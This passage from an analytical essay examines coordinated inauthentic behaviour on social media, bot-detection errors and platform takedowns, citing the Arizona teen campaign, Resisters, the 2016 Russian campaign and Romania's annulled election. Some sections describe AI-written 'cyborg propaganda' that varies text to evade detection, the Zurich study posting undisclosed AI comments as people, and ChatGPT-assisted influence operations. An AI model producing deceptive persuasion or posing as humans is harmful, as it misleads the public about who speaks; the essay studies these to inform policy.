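- The largest group, which often retweeted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, spread six posts about the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza. They blamed Israel or treated deleted Israeli posts as proof of its guilt.
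- Eight accounts that retweeted an Indian fact-checking organisation spread five posts claiming that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies. The clip came from a student protest in Egypt in 2013.
- An Indonesian-language group spread one post falsely reporting that Shani Louk, a woman abducted in the Hamas attack, was alive in a Gaza hospital.

Differences in group size alone are unlikely to explain this concentration. When the researchers randomly assigned the 12 "misleading" labels to posts 100,000 times, the labels fell within three or fewer groups only 3.9% of the time.

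The count is rough. A language model classified the posts, and a researcher checked only the 12 it labelled misleading, so the total leaves out any misleading posts the model missed. The definition of misleading also covered contested claims, and investigators still disagree about who caused the hospital explosion. The researchers counted only retweets, so they did not count a fourth group that pasted the same hospital claim into its own tweets.

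Most of the remaining groups shared advocacy, messages of religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. One retweeted Islamic greetings from a Pakistani religious organisation. Another asked for satellite internet access for Gaza during a communications blackout. In a third, every account pasted the same appeal for restraint, with a link to a ceasefire campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby in the United States. The lobby had launched the campaign openly on its own website.

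Even the Quaker appeal may have had inauthentic supporters. The accounts that pasted it retweeted heavily but, apart from one tweet in Chinese, wrote nothing else of their own in the data. Elmas and colleagues think a network of automated retweeting accounts may have been involved, but say confirming this would take further analysis. The data covered only tweets about the war, so a real supporter who usually wrote about other subjects might look much the same. If some of the accounts were automated, that would not show that the lobby arranged it or that everyone who shared the appeal was fake.

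Elmas and colleagues conclude that a platform that treated coordination as a sign of harm would misjudge most of the groups and might suppress legitimate collective action. They would focus suspensions on groups that are both coordinated and spreading misleading claims. In a simulation, removing the nine accounts that had retweeted the most misleading posts eliminated 18.6% of the coordinated retweets of those posts, and ended coordinated retweeting entirely for five of the 12 posts. Removing up to 30 of the accounts that were most active overall did not end it for any of the posts.

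This policy would protect the Quaker appeal, but it requires the platform to judge what is true, which judging behaviour was supposed to avoid. The truth of a report also doesn't show whether the accounts sharing it are authentic, since real people can sincerely share a false report and a network of fake accounts can share a true one.

### Coordination, inauthenticity and harm

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties that can occur in any combination. Activists can coordinate without deceiving anyone. Trolls who coordinate to harass someone do harm even if they use their own names. A person with one fake account deceives people without coordinating with anybody.

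Researchers have been much better at finding coordination than at telling whether it is authentic. Cinelli and colleagues note that some avoid the problem by assuming that exceptionally strong coordination is always malicious.

Fans show that people can act together without deception. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, reports that K-pop communities produced more than 6 billion tweets in 2019, including 100 million during a single awards show. Real people produced this volume, although it looked automated. Fans also organised during the Black Lives Matter protests and campaigned successfully for Twitter to restore the account of the singer Kim Jong-hyun.

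News publishers can look just as suspicious. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, studied 743 Facebook pages and groups that had repeatedly shared the same links within a minute of each other. These formed 19 networks, and the researchers classed only one as an influence operation. In that network, anonymous pages all shared content from one source. Some media groups showed the same pattern, with every page sharing everything, so the researchers could not distinguish them from the influence operation by coordination alone. The researchers had started from accounts that shared links fact-checkers had rated as problematic, so even a sample chosen for bad content contained many kinds of coordination.

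A 2020 campaign in Arizona mixed authentic and inauthentic accounts. Turning Point Action, a conservative group, paid teenagers to post in support of President Trump, mostly in replies to news stories. *Pro-Trump group pays teens to post online*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, describes how they copied lines from a shared document. They changed the beginning and end of each line and limited how often they repeated it to avoid automated detection. At least some used their own accounts, but they did not disclose who was paying them. The messages included a false claim that 28 million ballots had gone missing in the past four elections.

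According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives*, 35 Twitter accounts in the campaign posted 4,401 tweets with identical content. Many of the accounts had high bot scores, although people ran at least some of them.

Turning Point Action defended the work as "sincere political activism conducted by real people". Jake Hoffman, whose marketing firm Rally Forge ran it, said the teenagers could decide how much to reveal about themselves because they risked bullying and physical harm. That risk is a good reason to let teenagers withhold their names, but a post can disclose that someone paid for it without naming the writer.

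Facebook also found false identities. Facebook's *October 2020 CIB Report* (2020) records that the company removed 202 Facebook accounts, 54 pages and 76 Instagram accounts linked to Rally Forge. Anchorage Daily News' *Facebook bans marketing firm running troll farm for pro-Trump youth group* (2020) explains that the teenagers had used invented personas alongside their own accounts. It also reports that researchers at Stanford University considered most of the posts fairly standard advocacy, but thought the fake accounts and secret coordination set the operation apart from ordinary campaigning.

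Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor as saying that enlisting supporters to post in coordination is "a routine campaign practice". Without the invented personas, the teenagers' posts would have fallen outside Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They could still have broken Twitter's rules, which prohibited paying people for artificial amplification even if each person used only one account.

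### Real people posting AI-written messages

With AI, an organiser can run a similar campaign without invented personas or identical text. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". The organiser sends an instruction through an app, for example to oppose a tax bill. A language model writes a different post for each participant in that person's usual style. The participant approves the text and posts it from their own account. Software then measures the response and helps the organiser adjust the next instruction.

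At least part of this system is already on sale. A product called LogiVote writes a different comment for each supporter to post, and reporters have confirmed that it has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues pieced together the full process from several products, relying partly on the sellers' descriptions. Their evidence shows that the technology is available, but not how many political posts come from it or whether it changes anyone's mind.

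They argue both for and against such tools. Local activists opposing a large company might not be heard individually, and an app could let them pool their influence as workers do in a trade union. It could also help people who struggle to put their opinions into words. Under an authoritarian government, thousands of critics could post at once, so nobody would have to risk going first.

The argument against such tools is that participants approve opinions instead of expressing them, and readers mistake one organiser's campaign for spontaneous agreement. Kunst and colleagues would accept the comparison with a trade union only under four conditions. Poor groups must be able to use the tool on the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to see who is behind an instruction and who is paying, and to change the text substantially. The organiser must be identifiable and publicly accountable.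 In their view, the commercial products meet none of these conditions.

The conditions concern fairness and freedom as well as deception. People who sign a petition usually can't change its wording either, but nobody is misled, because everyone can see that they signed the same text. A rich organisation that openly runs a campaign app may have an unfair advantage without deceiving anyone. The second and fourth conditions are the most relevant to whether the accounts are inauthentic, because meeting them would reveal that the posts have a common source.

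Cyborg propaganda is also difficult to detect. Pacheco and colleagues expected paraphrased posts to still contain the same hashtags, but an organiser who knows this can vary the hashtags too. A sudden burst of posts might reveal the campaign, but news events and jokes also cause bursts. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that users who have never communicated can converge on the same behaviour in this way.

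### The protest that Facebook deleted

In the summer of 2018, activists in Washington were preparing to oppose "Unite the Right 2", a white supremacist rally on the anniversary of the deadly one in Charlottesville. A Facebook page called Resisters, which appeared to be run by feminists, created an event page called "No Unite the Right 2 – DC" for the counter-protest. About 2,600 users expressed interest and more than 600 said they would attend.

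On July 31, Facebook (2018) announced that it had removed Resisters and 31 other pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It also deleted the event. Facebook had found that false accounts helped run Resisters and recruited five genuine pages to co-host the event. An account belonging to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a covert campaign in the 2016 US election, had been an administrator of Resisters for seven minutes.

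Facebook did not attribute the accounts to the agency or to any other group or country. On a press call, Alex Stamos, then its chief security officer, called the seven-minute link "interesting but not determinative" (Facebook, 2018). The operators might have been the same agency with better methods, or someone copying it. Stamos argued that Facebook could still remove the accounts because its rule prohibited false identities, whoever was behind them.

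The organisers replied that the protest was real. Vice reported that a coalition of local groups had taken over the event page and filled it with its own messages, graphics and videos. Dylan Petrohilos, one of the organisers, controlled the page by then. Another activist, Brendan Orsinger, had helped run Resisters for months at the invitation of someone called "Mary", who avoided meeting in person. Orsinger came to believe that Mary was part of a disinformation campaign, but still objected to losing the event.

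Some of the evidence against Resisters was also weak on its own. Facebook mentioned that the operators of Resisters used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is connecting from. Petrohilos replied in *The Media Is Giving Facebook a Free Pass to Shut Down Activists*, published by In These Times, that activists commonly use them to avoid surveillance, and said, "I use a VPN every day".

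Facebook argued that it had to act quickly because the protest was less than two weeks away. It emailed Orsinger on the Monday evening to arrange a conversation, but deleted the event the next morning before they had spoken. It told the users who had shown interest what had happened and offered to publicise a replacement. The coalition's new event soon attracted almost as many people.

EFF (2018) objected that the organisers had no chance to show that they were running a genuine protest. It cited a precedent from Egypt in 2010, when Facebook removed the page "We Are All Khaled Said" because its administrator used a false name. After human rights groups intervened, Facebook restored the page on condition that another administrator took over. EFF later corrected its article to say that Facebook had not attributed the Washington accounts to any group.

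Facebook had good grounds for removing Resisters if it was right about the false identities. Those grounds did not extend to the event once local people were running it. People who planned to attend might have been wrong about who created the page, but not about whether there would be a protest or who was organising it. Facebook could have removed the false administrators and left Petrohilos in charge of the event, as some of the organisers suggested.

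### What makes coordination wrongful

These cases suggest four features that might make coordination wrongful. A classifier can observe some of them much better than others.

| Feature | How it can mislead people | What a platform can observe |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | One person can pass for many | Shared devices, connections and account histories |
| Hidden control | Readers don't know who is directing the posts | Similar posts and timing, but rarely who gave the instruction |
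| Undisclosed pay | The writer may not hold the opinion | Usually nothing, because the money changes hands elsewhere |
| False independence | Readers think people reached the same view separately | Similarity, but not what readers believe about it |

A false identity is not always wrong. Someone who uses 50 invented names deceives people about how many hold an opinion, but a dissident who uses one may not. Paying people to campaign is common, and misleads readers mainly when they mistake a paid message for a volunteer's. Organisers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, especially if the police might arrest them.

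False independence better explains what is wrong in the clearest cases. It deceives people in the same way as one person writing ten people's answers to a question. Kunst and colleagues likewise suggest that the central moral problem with cyborg propaganda may be deception about where the influence comes from, more than the use of AI to write the posts.

A campaign's appearance of independence can be only partly false. Suppose 1,000 people post messages that an organiser's software wrote for them, and all of them agree with what they post. Readers would be right to conclude that 1,000 people support the view, but wrong to conclude that each of them noticed the problem independently. If the organiser paid the participants, even their support is in doubt. Such a campaign misleads people less than 1,000 fake accounts would, so a platform has less reason to remove it.

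An organiser can avoid the deception by being open, as the Quaker lobby was when it put its name to the campaign. Many cases fall between full openness and full concealment. Rogers and Righetti describe Facebook pages with grassroots-sounding names that identified themselves but did not disclose their connection to the Daily Wire, the US media company whose stories they shared. A detector that uses only the shared links can't distinguish those pages from pages that disclose the connection.

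A high coordination score therefore gives a platform good reason to investigate accounts, but not to suspend them. The detector fails the sensitivity test from the stadium example, because it would have flagged the accounts that pasted the Quaker appeal even if they belonged to real supporters, who would have pasted the same words. The matching text is good evidence of a common source, but poor evidence that the source was hidden.

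### Evidence that would settle a case

The evidence a platform needs depends on which deception it suspects. To show that one person is posing as many, it could look for technical signs of a single user, such as 50 accounts that always log in from the same phone. It should still interpret these signs carefully, since a family or a campaign office may share equipment. If the account owners can show that they are different people, they have answered the suspicion of false identity, though they may still be hiding a common employer.

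Coordination can be stronger evidence if it depends on information that is not yet public. Stamos warned that coincidences happen, and gave much more weight to signs that two groups shared such information. If several accounts post a campaign's words before the campaign publishes them, their owners probably had access to its plans, whereas anyone could copy the words afterwards.

Evidence of pay and direction usually comes from outside the platform. In the Arizona case, reporters learned of the shared document and the wages from people who knew the teenagers, including a father who spoke on the record. Election finance records showed that Turning Point Action had paid Rally Forge $221,349 that year. Twitter and Facebook began removing accounts only after the reporters asked about them.

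Such evidence may still not show who was responsible. Facebook did not penalise Turning Point because it could not determine how much the group's leaders knew about the fake accounts. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* notes that hiring an agency may allow a client to plausibly deny involvement. A platform can remove the false accounts without knowing who was responsible, but it would need to know before punishing the client.

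A platform can also look for evidence that clears a group, by searching for the repeated text on a public campaign site, checking whether the posts link to that site, and asking the organisation whether it issued the appeal. For the Quaker campaign, these checks would show that the appeal was open, and the platform could then examine the individual accounts for automation. If it still removed the whole group, it would be extending its rule from deception to organised speech.

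Evidence about a group does not prove that each member broke the rules. Rally Forge's network contained both invented personas and teenagers' own accounts, and the Resisters network had drawn in activists who did not know about the false identities. A platform would need to determine separately which accounts were false and, if its rules also prohibit undisclosed pay, which real people had accepted it.

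## How much harm inauthentic accounts do

Gathering strong evidence takes time, and whether a platform can reasonably wait depends on how much harm the accounts do in the meantime. The threshold also depends on how that harm compares with the harm of wrongful removal. The most carefully measured case is the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter before the 2016 US election.

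### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling company YouGov asked them about political issues and the candidates in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to the agency.

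Russian posts could have reached an estimated 32 million Americans, but most of them would have come across very few. About 15 people, 1% of the respondents, received 70% of the exposure, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mainly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

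People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not differ meaningfully from people with fewer in how their opinions or votes changed. The best estimate was that exposure reduced Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the campaign affected nobody else and worked equally well in every state, a rise of 0.78 points among them would have moved about 0.16% of all voters from Hillary Clinton to Trump, changing the gap between them by 0.33 points. Trump won Michigan by 0.23 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.77, so the campaign could have decided Michigan, but Clinton needed the other two states as well.

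The result has other limits. Nobody assigned the posts at random, so people who received many of them may have differed from others in ways the researchers did not measure. People also may not have read the posts that appeared in their feeds. The study leaves out Facebook and the hacking of political opponents, and it depends on Twitter's list of Russian accounts, which may be incomplete. Few undecided voters received many of the posts, so the study can't establish how they would have responded to heavy exposure.

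About 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds. Suspending those accounts would have prevented most of the exposure, while many of the others reached almost nobody. If other campaigns are similar, a platform that lowers its threshold may catch many more fake accounts without preventing much more harm.

### Romania's annulled election

On December 6, 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after the first round. The Rio Times' *Why Romania's Court Cancelled a Presidential Election* (2026) describes the winner of that round, Călin Georgescu, as an outsider. His win followed heavy promotion on TikTok, so the case looks like the disaster that supporters of precaution fear.

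The court relied on declassified intelligence reports. It found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage through undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology, but it did not estimate how many votes this had changed or how much fake accounts had contributed. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, has since said that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

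According to Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, prosecutors allege that Bogdan Peșchir put millions of euros into promoting Georgescu on TikTok, although Georgescu declared no campaign spending. They say the money went to influencers and other users, partly as rewards during live broadcasts, to persuade people to vote for Georgescu. These allegations come from a request for Peșchir's arrest, not from a court's findings.

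In another case, money that the National Liberal Party had intended for its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, ended up funding a campaign for his rival Georgescu. The firm Kensington Communication complained to prosecutors in 2024, and Neag (2026), in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate*, reports that the case was still open two years after the annulment.

The annulment remains in dispute. In November 2026 the nationalist party AUR presented a report of more than 400 pages on how the state had annulled the votes of 9.4 million people. In it, AUR makes accusations against the court, the secret services and the European Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). The presidency replied that the report "brings no new arguments to the legal debate" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*).

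Even if the prosecutors are right, a better detector of fake accounts might not have prevented much of this, because influencers who are secretly paid to promote a candidate can use genuine accounts. Fake accounts may have spread the influencers' posts further, but the court's ruling does not show by how much.

The annulment shows that manipulation can do great harm whether or not it changes many votes, because the court responded by voiding 9.4 million people's votes. Eady and colleagues make a similar point about the United States, where they think the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

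### Persuasion in experiments and in a feed

Language models can hold thousands of tailored conversations at once, which the accounts in the 2016 campaign could not do. Hause Lin and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in 2025 in which 2,306 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

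Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, in experiments published in *Science* the same year. Having a conversation with a model changed people's opinions more than reading a short message it had written. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These experiments show what a model can do when someone gives it their attention for several minutes. On social media, people scroll past most posts and see other people's replies to the ones they read. If a fake account produced the full 3.9-point shift in 1% of the people who came across it and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be about 0.04 points. Advertising experiments outside the laboratory also suggest small effects. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements about political issues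 moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations.

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to a live test in late 2024 and early 2025, when they secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum, from accounts that posed as people. They reported in a draft paper that these comments changed readers' minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They decided not to publish the paper after the forum's users objected to the deception. People post on this forum to have their opinions challenged, so the result may not apply to an ordinary feed.

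All these experiments tested individual arguments, but the moral argument about false numbers concerns many accounts that seem to agree. Schroeder and colleagues expect a fake consensus to be powerful because people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. They say this harm could occur under certain conditions, such as when a platform's algorithm rewards coordinated posts.

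Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated such campaigns with up to 100,000 AI agents, some playing ordinary users and others working for the campaign. They compared the users' simulated beliefs with those in a matching run without the campaign. When a simulated user came across a post, a language model assessed it, and a rule the researchers had chosen in advance determined how far the user's belief moved. The simulation can help researchers trace how a message reaches people, but the message's simulated effect on beliefs depends on that rule. Olejnik and colleagues say the simulation does not estimate real-world persuasion.

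### The campaigns OpenAI exposed in 2026

Evidence from actual campaigns shows more clearly how far their messages spread than whether anyone believes them. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its influence on public opinion is still in question.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. In one, Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They also created fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the false claims drew enough attention for fact-checkers and officials to rebut them.

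The operators claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority in an email telling schools there to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But it warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

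In the second campaign, Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 according to how far they spread. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports ratings of 5 for the Russian campaign, 4 for the Iranian articles and 2 for the Iranian comments. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI had exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. A platform could have suspended every account that posted the Iranian comments without affecting the higher-rated articles.

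In June, OpenAI reported similarly weak results for campaigns in which accounts posing as Americans criticised data centres. According to CyberScoop, there was little evidence that the campaigns attracted attention outside their own networks. CyberScoop also points out that OpenAI has a financial interest in data centres.

Even high engagement can be misleading. In an operation that OpenAI reported earlier, two TikTok videos together received 25,000 likes, and posts from the main X account typically received about 10,000 views each. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI sneer review* explains that the operators had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments, so some of the likes and views may also have been fake.

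### Harassment, fraud and distrust

A campaign can also do serious harm without changing anyone's vote. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad, which appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. This description is based partly on what one participant told ChatGPT. Operators posted in bulk, forged documents and impersonated US officials to intimidate critics.

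They also filed abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts. This works best on platforms that suspend accounts readily, so a platform that lowers its removal threshold to protect dissidents from fake accounts could make it easier for the same operators to get the dissidents suspended.

Later in the year, China-linked users asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) records that the company's models refused to write personal attacks on Li. OpenAI found that the operation did not spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, but spread is a poor measure of harassment because an abusive message can do harm even if only its target sees it.

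A fake account with no followers can also do harm through fraud. In a romance scam, someone poses as a prospective partner to obtain money, and may take a person's savings using a single fake account. A platform therefore has good reason to act quickly against a suspected scammer, and it may have better evidence than a bot score, such as requests for money or complaints from earlier victims.

Distrust is harder to measure. If people believe that many accounts are fake, they may ignore real people they don't know. Schroeder and colleagues expect users and algorithms to rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would draw attention away from ordinary people. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, because discovering a fake network can spread as much confusion as the network itself. They also see a possible benefit: people may trust professional journalism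 more.

### Small averages and rare disasters

A few people can be severely harmed even when the average effect is near zero. If one of the 1,496 respondents in the Twitter study had changed their vote because of Russian posts, the average would have moved by only 0.07 percentage points, far too little for the study to detect. The average would move just as little if a campaign drove one person in 1,496 out of public life.

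The average can also hide a rare disaster. If one campaign in 1,000 changes the result of an election and the rest achieve nothing, a study of a single campaign will almost certainly find no effect. Even if each campaign had a 10% chance of changing a result, there would be about a 4% chance that a study of 30 included none that did. The Twitter study is therefore good evidence about one campaign but weak evidence about the worst that fake accounts can do.

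This strengthens the case for precaution, but only if the chance of disaster is high enough. In the earlier worked example, the looser threshold removed 60,000 more fake accounts than the strict one, but also 93,100 more accounts belonging to real people. Suppose those fakes had a 1% chance of changing the result of a national election and did no other harm, and that removing them would eliminate that chance. The looser threshold would be worthwhile only if changing the result was worse than wrongly suspending 9.31 million people, about as many as voted in Romania's annulled election. Some people would accept that trade. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, changing the result would have to be worse than wrongly suspending 931 million people.

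Nobody knows the real probability, and defenders of precaution can fairly say that a platform should not assume it is tiny. But when a platform considers lowering its threshold, the relevant probability is the one for the accounts that only the lower threshold would catch. If a few accounts produce most of a campaign's exposure, as in 2016, a platform could remove much of the risk by having investigators examine suspicious accounts with large audiences.

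### What platform data could settle

Platforms could answer some of these questions from their own records. They know which posts appeared on a user's screen and for how long, so they could measure exposure much better than the Twitter study, which measured only possible exposure.

A platform could also measure the harm done by accounts that score just below its threshold for removal, since these matter most to its choice of threshold. It could follow a random sample of them for several months and record how many people they reached and how many they defrauded or harassed. If they did almost no harm, there would be little reason to lower the threshold.

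A platform that had decided to remove a propaganda network could measure how well the propaganda persuades people by first hiding the network's posts from a random half of users for a few days, then surveying both halves. The experiment would not add propaganda to anyone's feed, but the other half would see it for longer than if the platform had removed the network at once. That delay would be unacceptable if the network was defrauding or threatening people.

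Such an experiment would have to be enormous to detect small effects on votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a shift of 0.1 percentage points in a close two-candidate race, researchers would need to know the votes of about 4 million people in each half. Platforms have enough users but don't know how they vote, and surveys on that scale are impractical.

An experiment on one network also could not establish how often campaigns cause disasters. Researchers would need records from many elections, including those in which platforms found nothing suspicious at the time, and would then have to investigate the closest results individually, using financial records as well as platform data.

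## Which people and groups are removed by mistake

An average error rate does not show which users are wrongly suspended. A platform that wrongly suspends 1% of its genuine users might make these mistakes almost at random, or it might suspend one in ten of the people who write in a particular language and hardly anyone else. In the second case, a community could lose many of its journalists, traders and organisers at once.

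### Detectors trained on English

Researchers have trained bot detectors mostly on English-language posts from Twitter (now X). Ng and colleagues surveyed 51 detectors from 2015 to 2024 and found that 48 (94%) were trained on X data and 43 (84%) mainly on posts in English. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, many detectors for other languages still rely on classifiers trained on English. Platforms have far more data, but outsiders don't know how well it covers smaller languages.

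Ng and colleagues also tested a multilingual detector, BotBuster, on nine collections of accounts labelled by hand. They report average accuracy of 98.7% for users who wrote mainly in English and 96.9% for everyone else. Their table mistakenly gives the same non-English figures in two rows, and using the corrected row from the appendix raises the second average to 97.2%.

These averages give a collection of 1,066 accounts as much weight as one of 68,145. If every account counts equally, BotBuster was wrong about 0.8% of the English users and 3.4% of the non-English users. But two-thirds of the errors on non-English users come from a single collection, so the difference may be due as much to that collection as to language.

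Accuracy also differs from the false positive rate. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 accounts, 50 of them fake, and is wrong about 28. Its accuracy is 97.2% whether it misses 28 fakes and flags no people, or catches every fake and flags 28 people. Ng and colleagues do not separate the two errors, so their test can't show that people who write in other languages are more likely to lose their accounts.

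The hand labels may be unreliable too. Gallwitz and Kreil found that many accounts labelled as bots in the same repository were clearly not automated. Labelling may be harder for people working in a second language. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reports an experiment in which native English speakers scored 0.516 at spotting bots and non-native speakers scored 0.153, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and the detection rate.

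Older tests of Botometer give more direct evidence of false positives. In *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2019) examined 450 accounts that had spread religious hatred in Arabic and rated how much each behaved like a bot. In about 13% of cases, Botometer gave a high score to an account that the researchers had rated low. One possible cause was Islamic apps that post on a user's behalf. These errors occurred even though the researchers used Botometer's language-independent score, which ignores the words of a post.

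Botometer's makers reported in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) that it tended to give high bot scores to people who tweeted in several languages. *Social Bots* (2017) found that the content of German users' posts looked more bot-like than the worldwide average, perhaps because software is worse at judging emotional tone in German.

Programs that look for AI-written text may add to these errors. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison of 16 such programs, which more often labelled essays by learners of English as machine-written. A platform that treated this label as a sign of a bot would be more likely to remove immigrants and other second-language writers by mistake.

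### Unusual habits and shared devices

A classifier can treat honest people with uncommon habits as abnormal, whatever language they use. Botometer's makers found that it misclassified some unusually active users, as well as organisations whose staff shared an account. Other accounts looked automated because a connected app copied their owners' posts from another platform.

Ng and colleagues note that norms about posting frequency, self-presentation and device sharing differ between regions. In parts of Southeast Asia and Africa, people often use social media collectively or to earn money. If a family of five has one phone and five accounts, the shared device makes them look like one person with five identities. Sharing one account would avoid that suspicion but break Facebook's rules. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* lists use of an account by more than one person as a ground for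 seeking further information and then restricting or disabling the account.

Some of the people affected have described their experiences on Reddit, where Ng and colleagues searched the sections on Instagram, Facebook and Twitter for "I'm a bot" and read 60 threads. They judged 41 relevant, though they list one of them twice. One user had unfollowed 2,000 people in a week, while others suspected they had liked too many posts or scrolled too fast. In 17 threads, users mentioned losing access or having trouble logging in.

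These threads illustrate the problem but do not measure it. The writers chose to complain and did so in English, so someone in rural Indonesia who shares a phone and doesn't speak English would probably not be among them. The platforms also did not confirm why they had removed the accounts.

Members of the public mostly suspect established accounts. Elmas found that the accounts people looked up on Botometer had a median age of 1,418 days, about twice that of active accounts in general, and nearly four times as many followers. Only 4.4% were 30 days old or younger, compared with 9.2% of active accounts, and about 62% wrote mainly in English, compared with 34% of the wider sample. Elmas also cites research showing that Twitter users increasingly call others bots to discredit them in political arguments. A platform that acts on users' reports may therefore penalize people by mistake whom a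 classifier would not have flagged.

### Names that Facebook did not believe

In 2014 Facebook deactivated dozens of accounts belonging to drag performers who used their stage names. MPR News' *Facebook apologizes for name policy that affected LGBT community* (2014) quotes Chris Cox, the company's chief product officer, as saying that one person had reported several hundred such accounts as fake. Facebook had missed the pattern among the several hundred thousand fake-name reports it processed every week, 99% of which concerned "bad actors doing bad things".

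Even if the 99% figure was right, 300,000 reports a week would include 3,000 about people who had done nothing wrong. These people were more likely than other users to have names that strangers found implausible, or enemies who wanted them removed.

Cox said the rule required people to use the name they used in real life, which did not have to be their legal name. Facebook therefore misapplied its own rule when it told a performer called Sister Roma to use a name like the one on a driving licence, as EFF describes.

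Native Americans had similar trouble, although many were using their legal names. Bogado (2015) interviewed 42 Native people about their experiences with Facebook for *How White Separatists Disable Native American Facebook Accounts*. The company said it relied on reports from users and that its staff checked identity documents by hand. Staff who had never seen a Shoshone surname such as "Has No Horse" might easily think it was a joke. One user boasted on a white supremacist group's Facebook page of targeting the Lakota author Dana Lone Hill, whom Facebook locked out for almost a week.

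Chase Iron Eyes, a lawyer from the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, twice sent Facebook a tribal identity card that was valid for voting in North Dakota. Facebook kept the account disabled and required a state card. Lance Browneyes, an artist, appeared on the site as "Lance Brown" for two days because Facebook would not accept the full surname while it checked the documents.

More than a dozen of the people Bogado spoke to had changed their names on Facebook, mostly to ordinary English ones such as "James Johnson". They said Facebook had never disabled an account under one of these names. The rule against false names had led these people to adopt names that were false but drew less suspicion than their real ones.

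The rule can also expose people to harm after Facebook accepts that they are genuine. Global Voices' *Stopped and Frisked by Facebook* (2015) describes an Indian woman who leaves out her surname in daily life because it reveals her caste. When Facebook restored her account, it displayed her full name.

Facebook later relaxed the policy. Snyder (2015), in *Facebook is making a big change to a controversial policy*, reported that Facebook was changing its name verification so that people could use a name other than their given one. Members of Facebook groups can now use a nickname if the administrators allow it, according to Engadget's *Meta is bringing usernames to Facebook Groups*. The main rule still requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life.

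People made and reviewed the reports, so a more accurate bot detector would not have prevented these mistakes. Facebook needed reviewers who knew the naming customs, and a rule that distinguished deceptive names from those that were merely unfamiliar, such as the stage name by which audiences know a performer.

### Tunisia, May 2020

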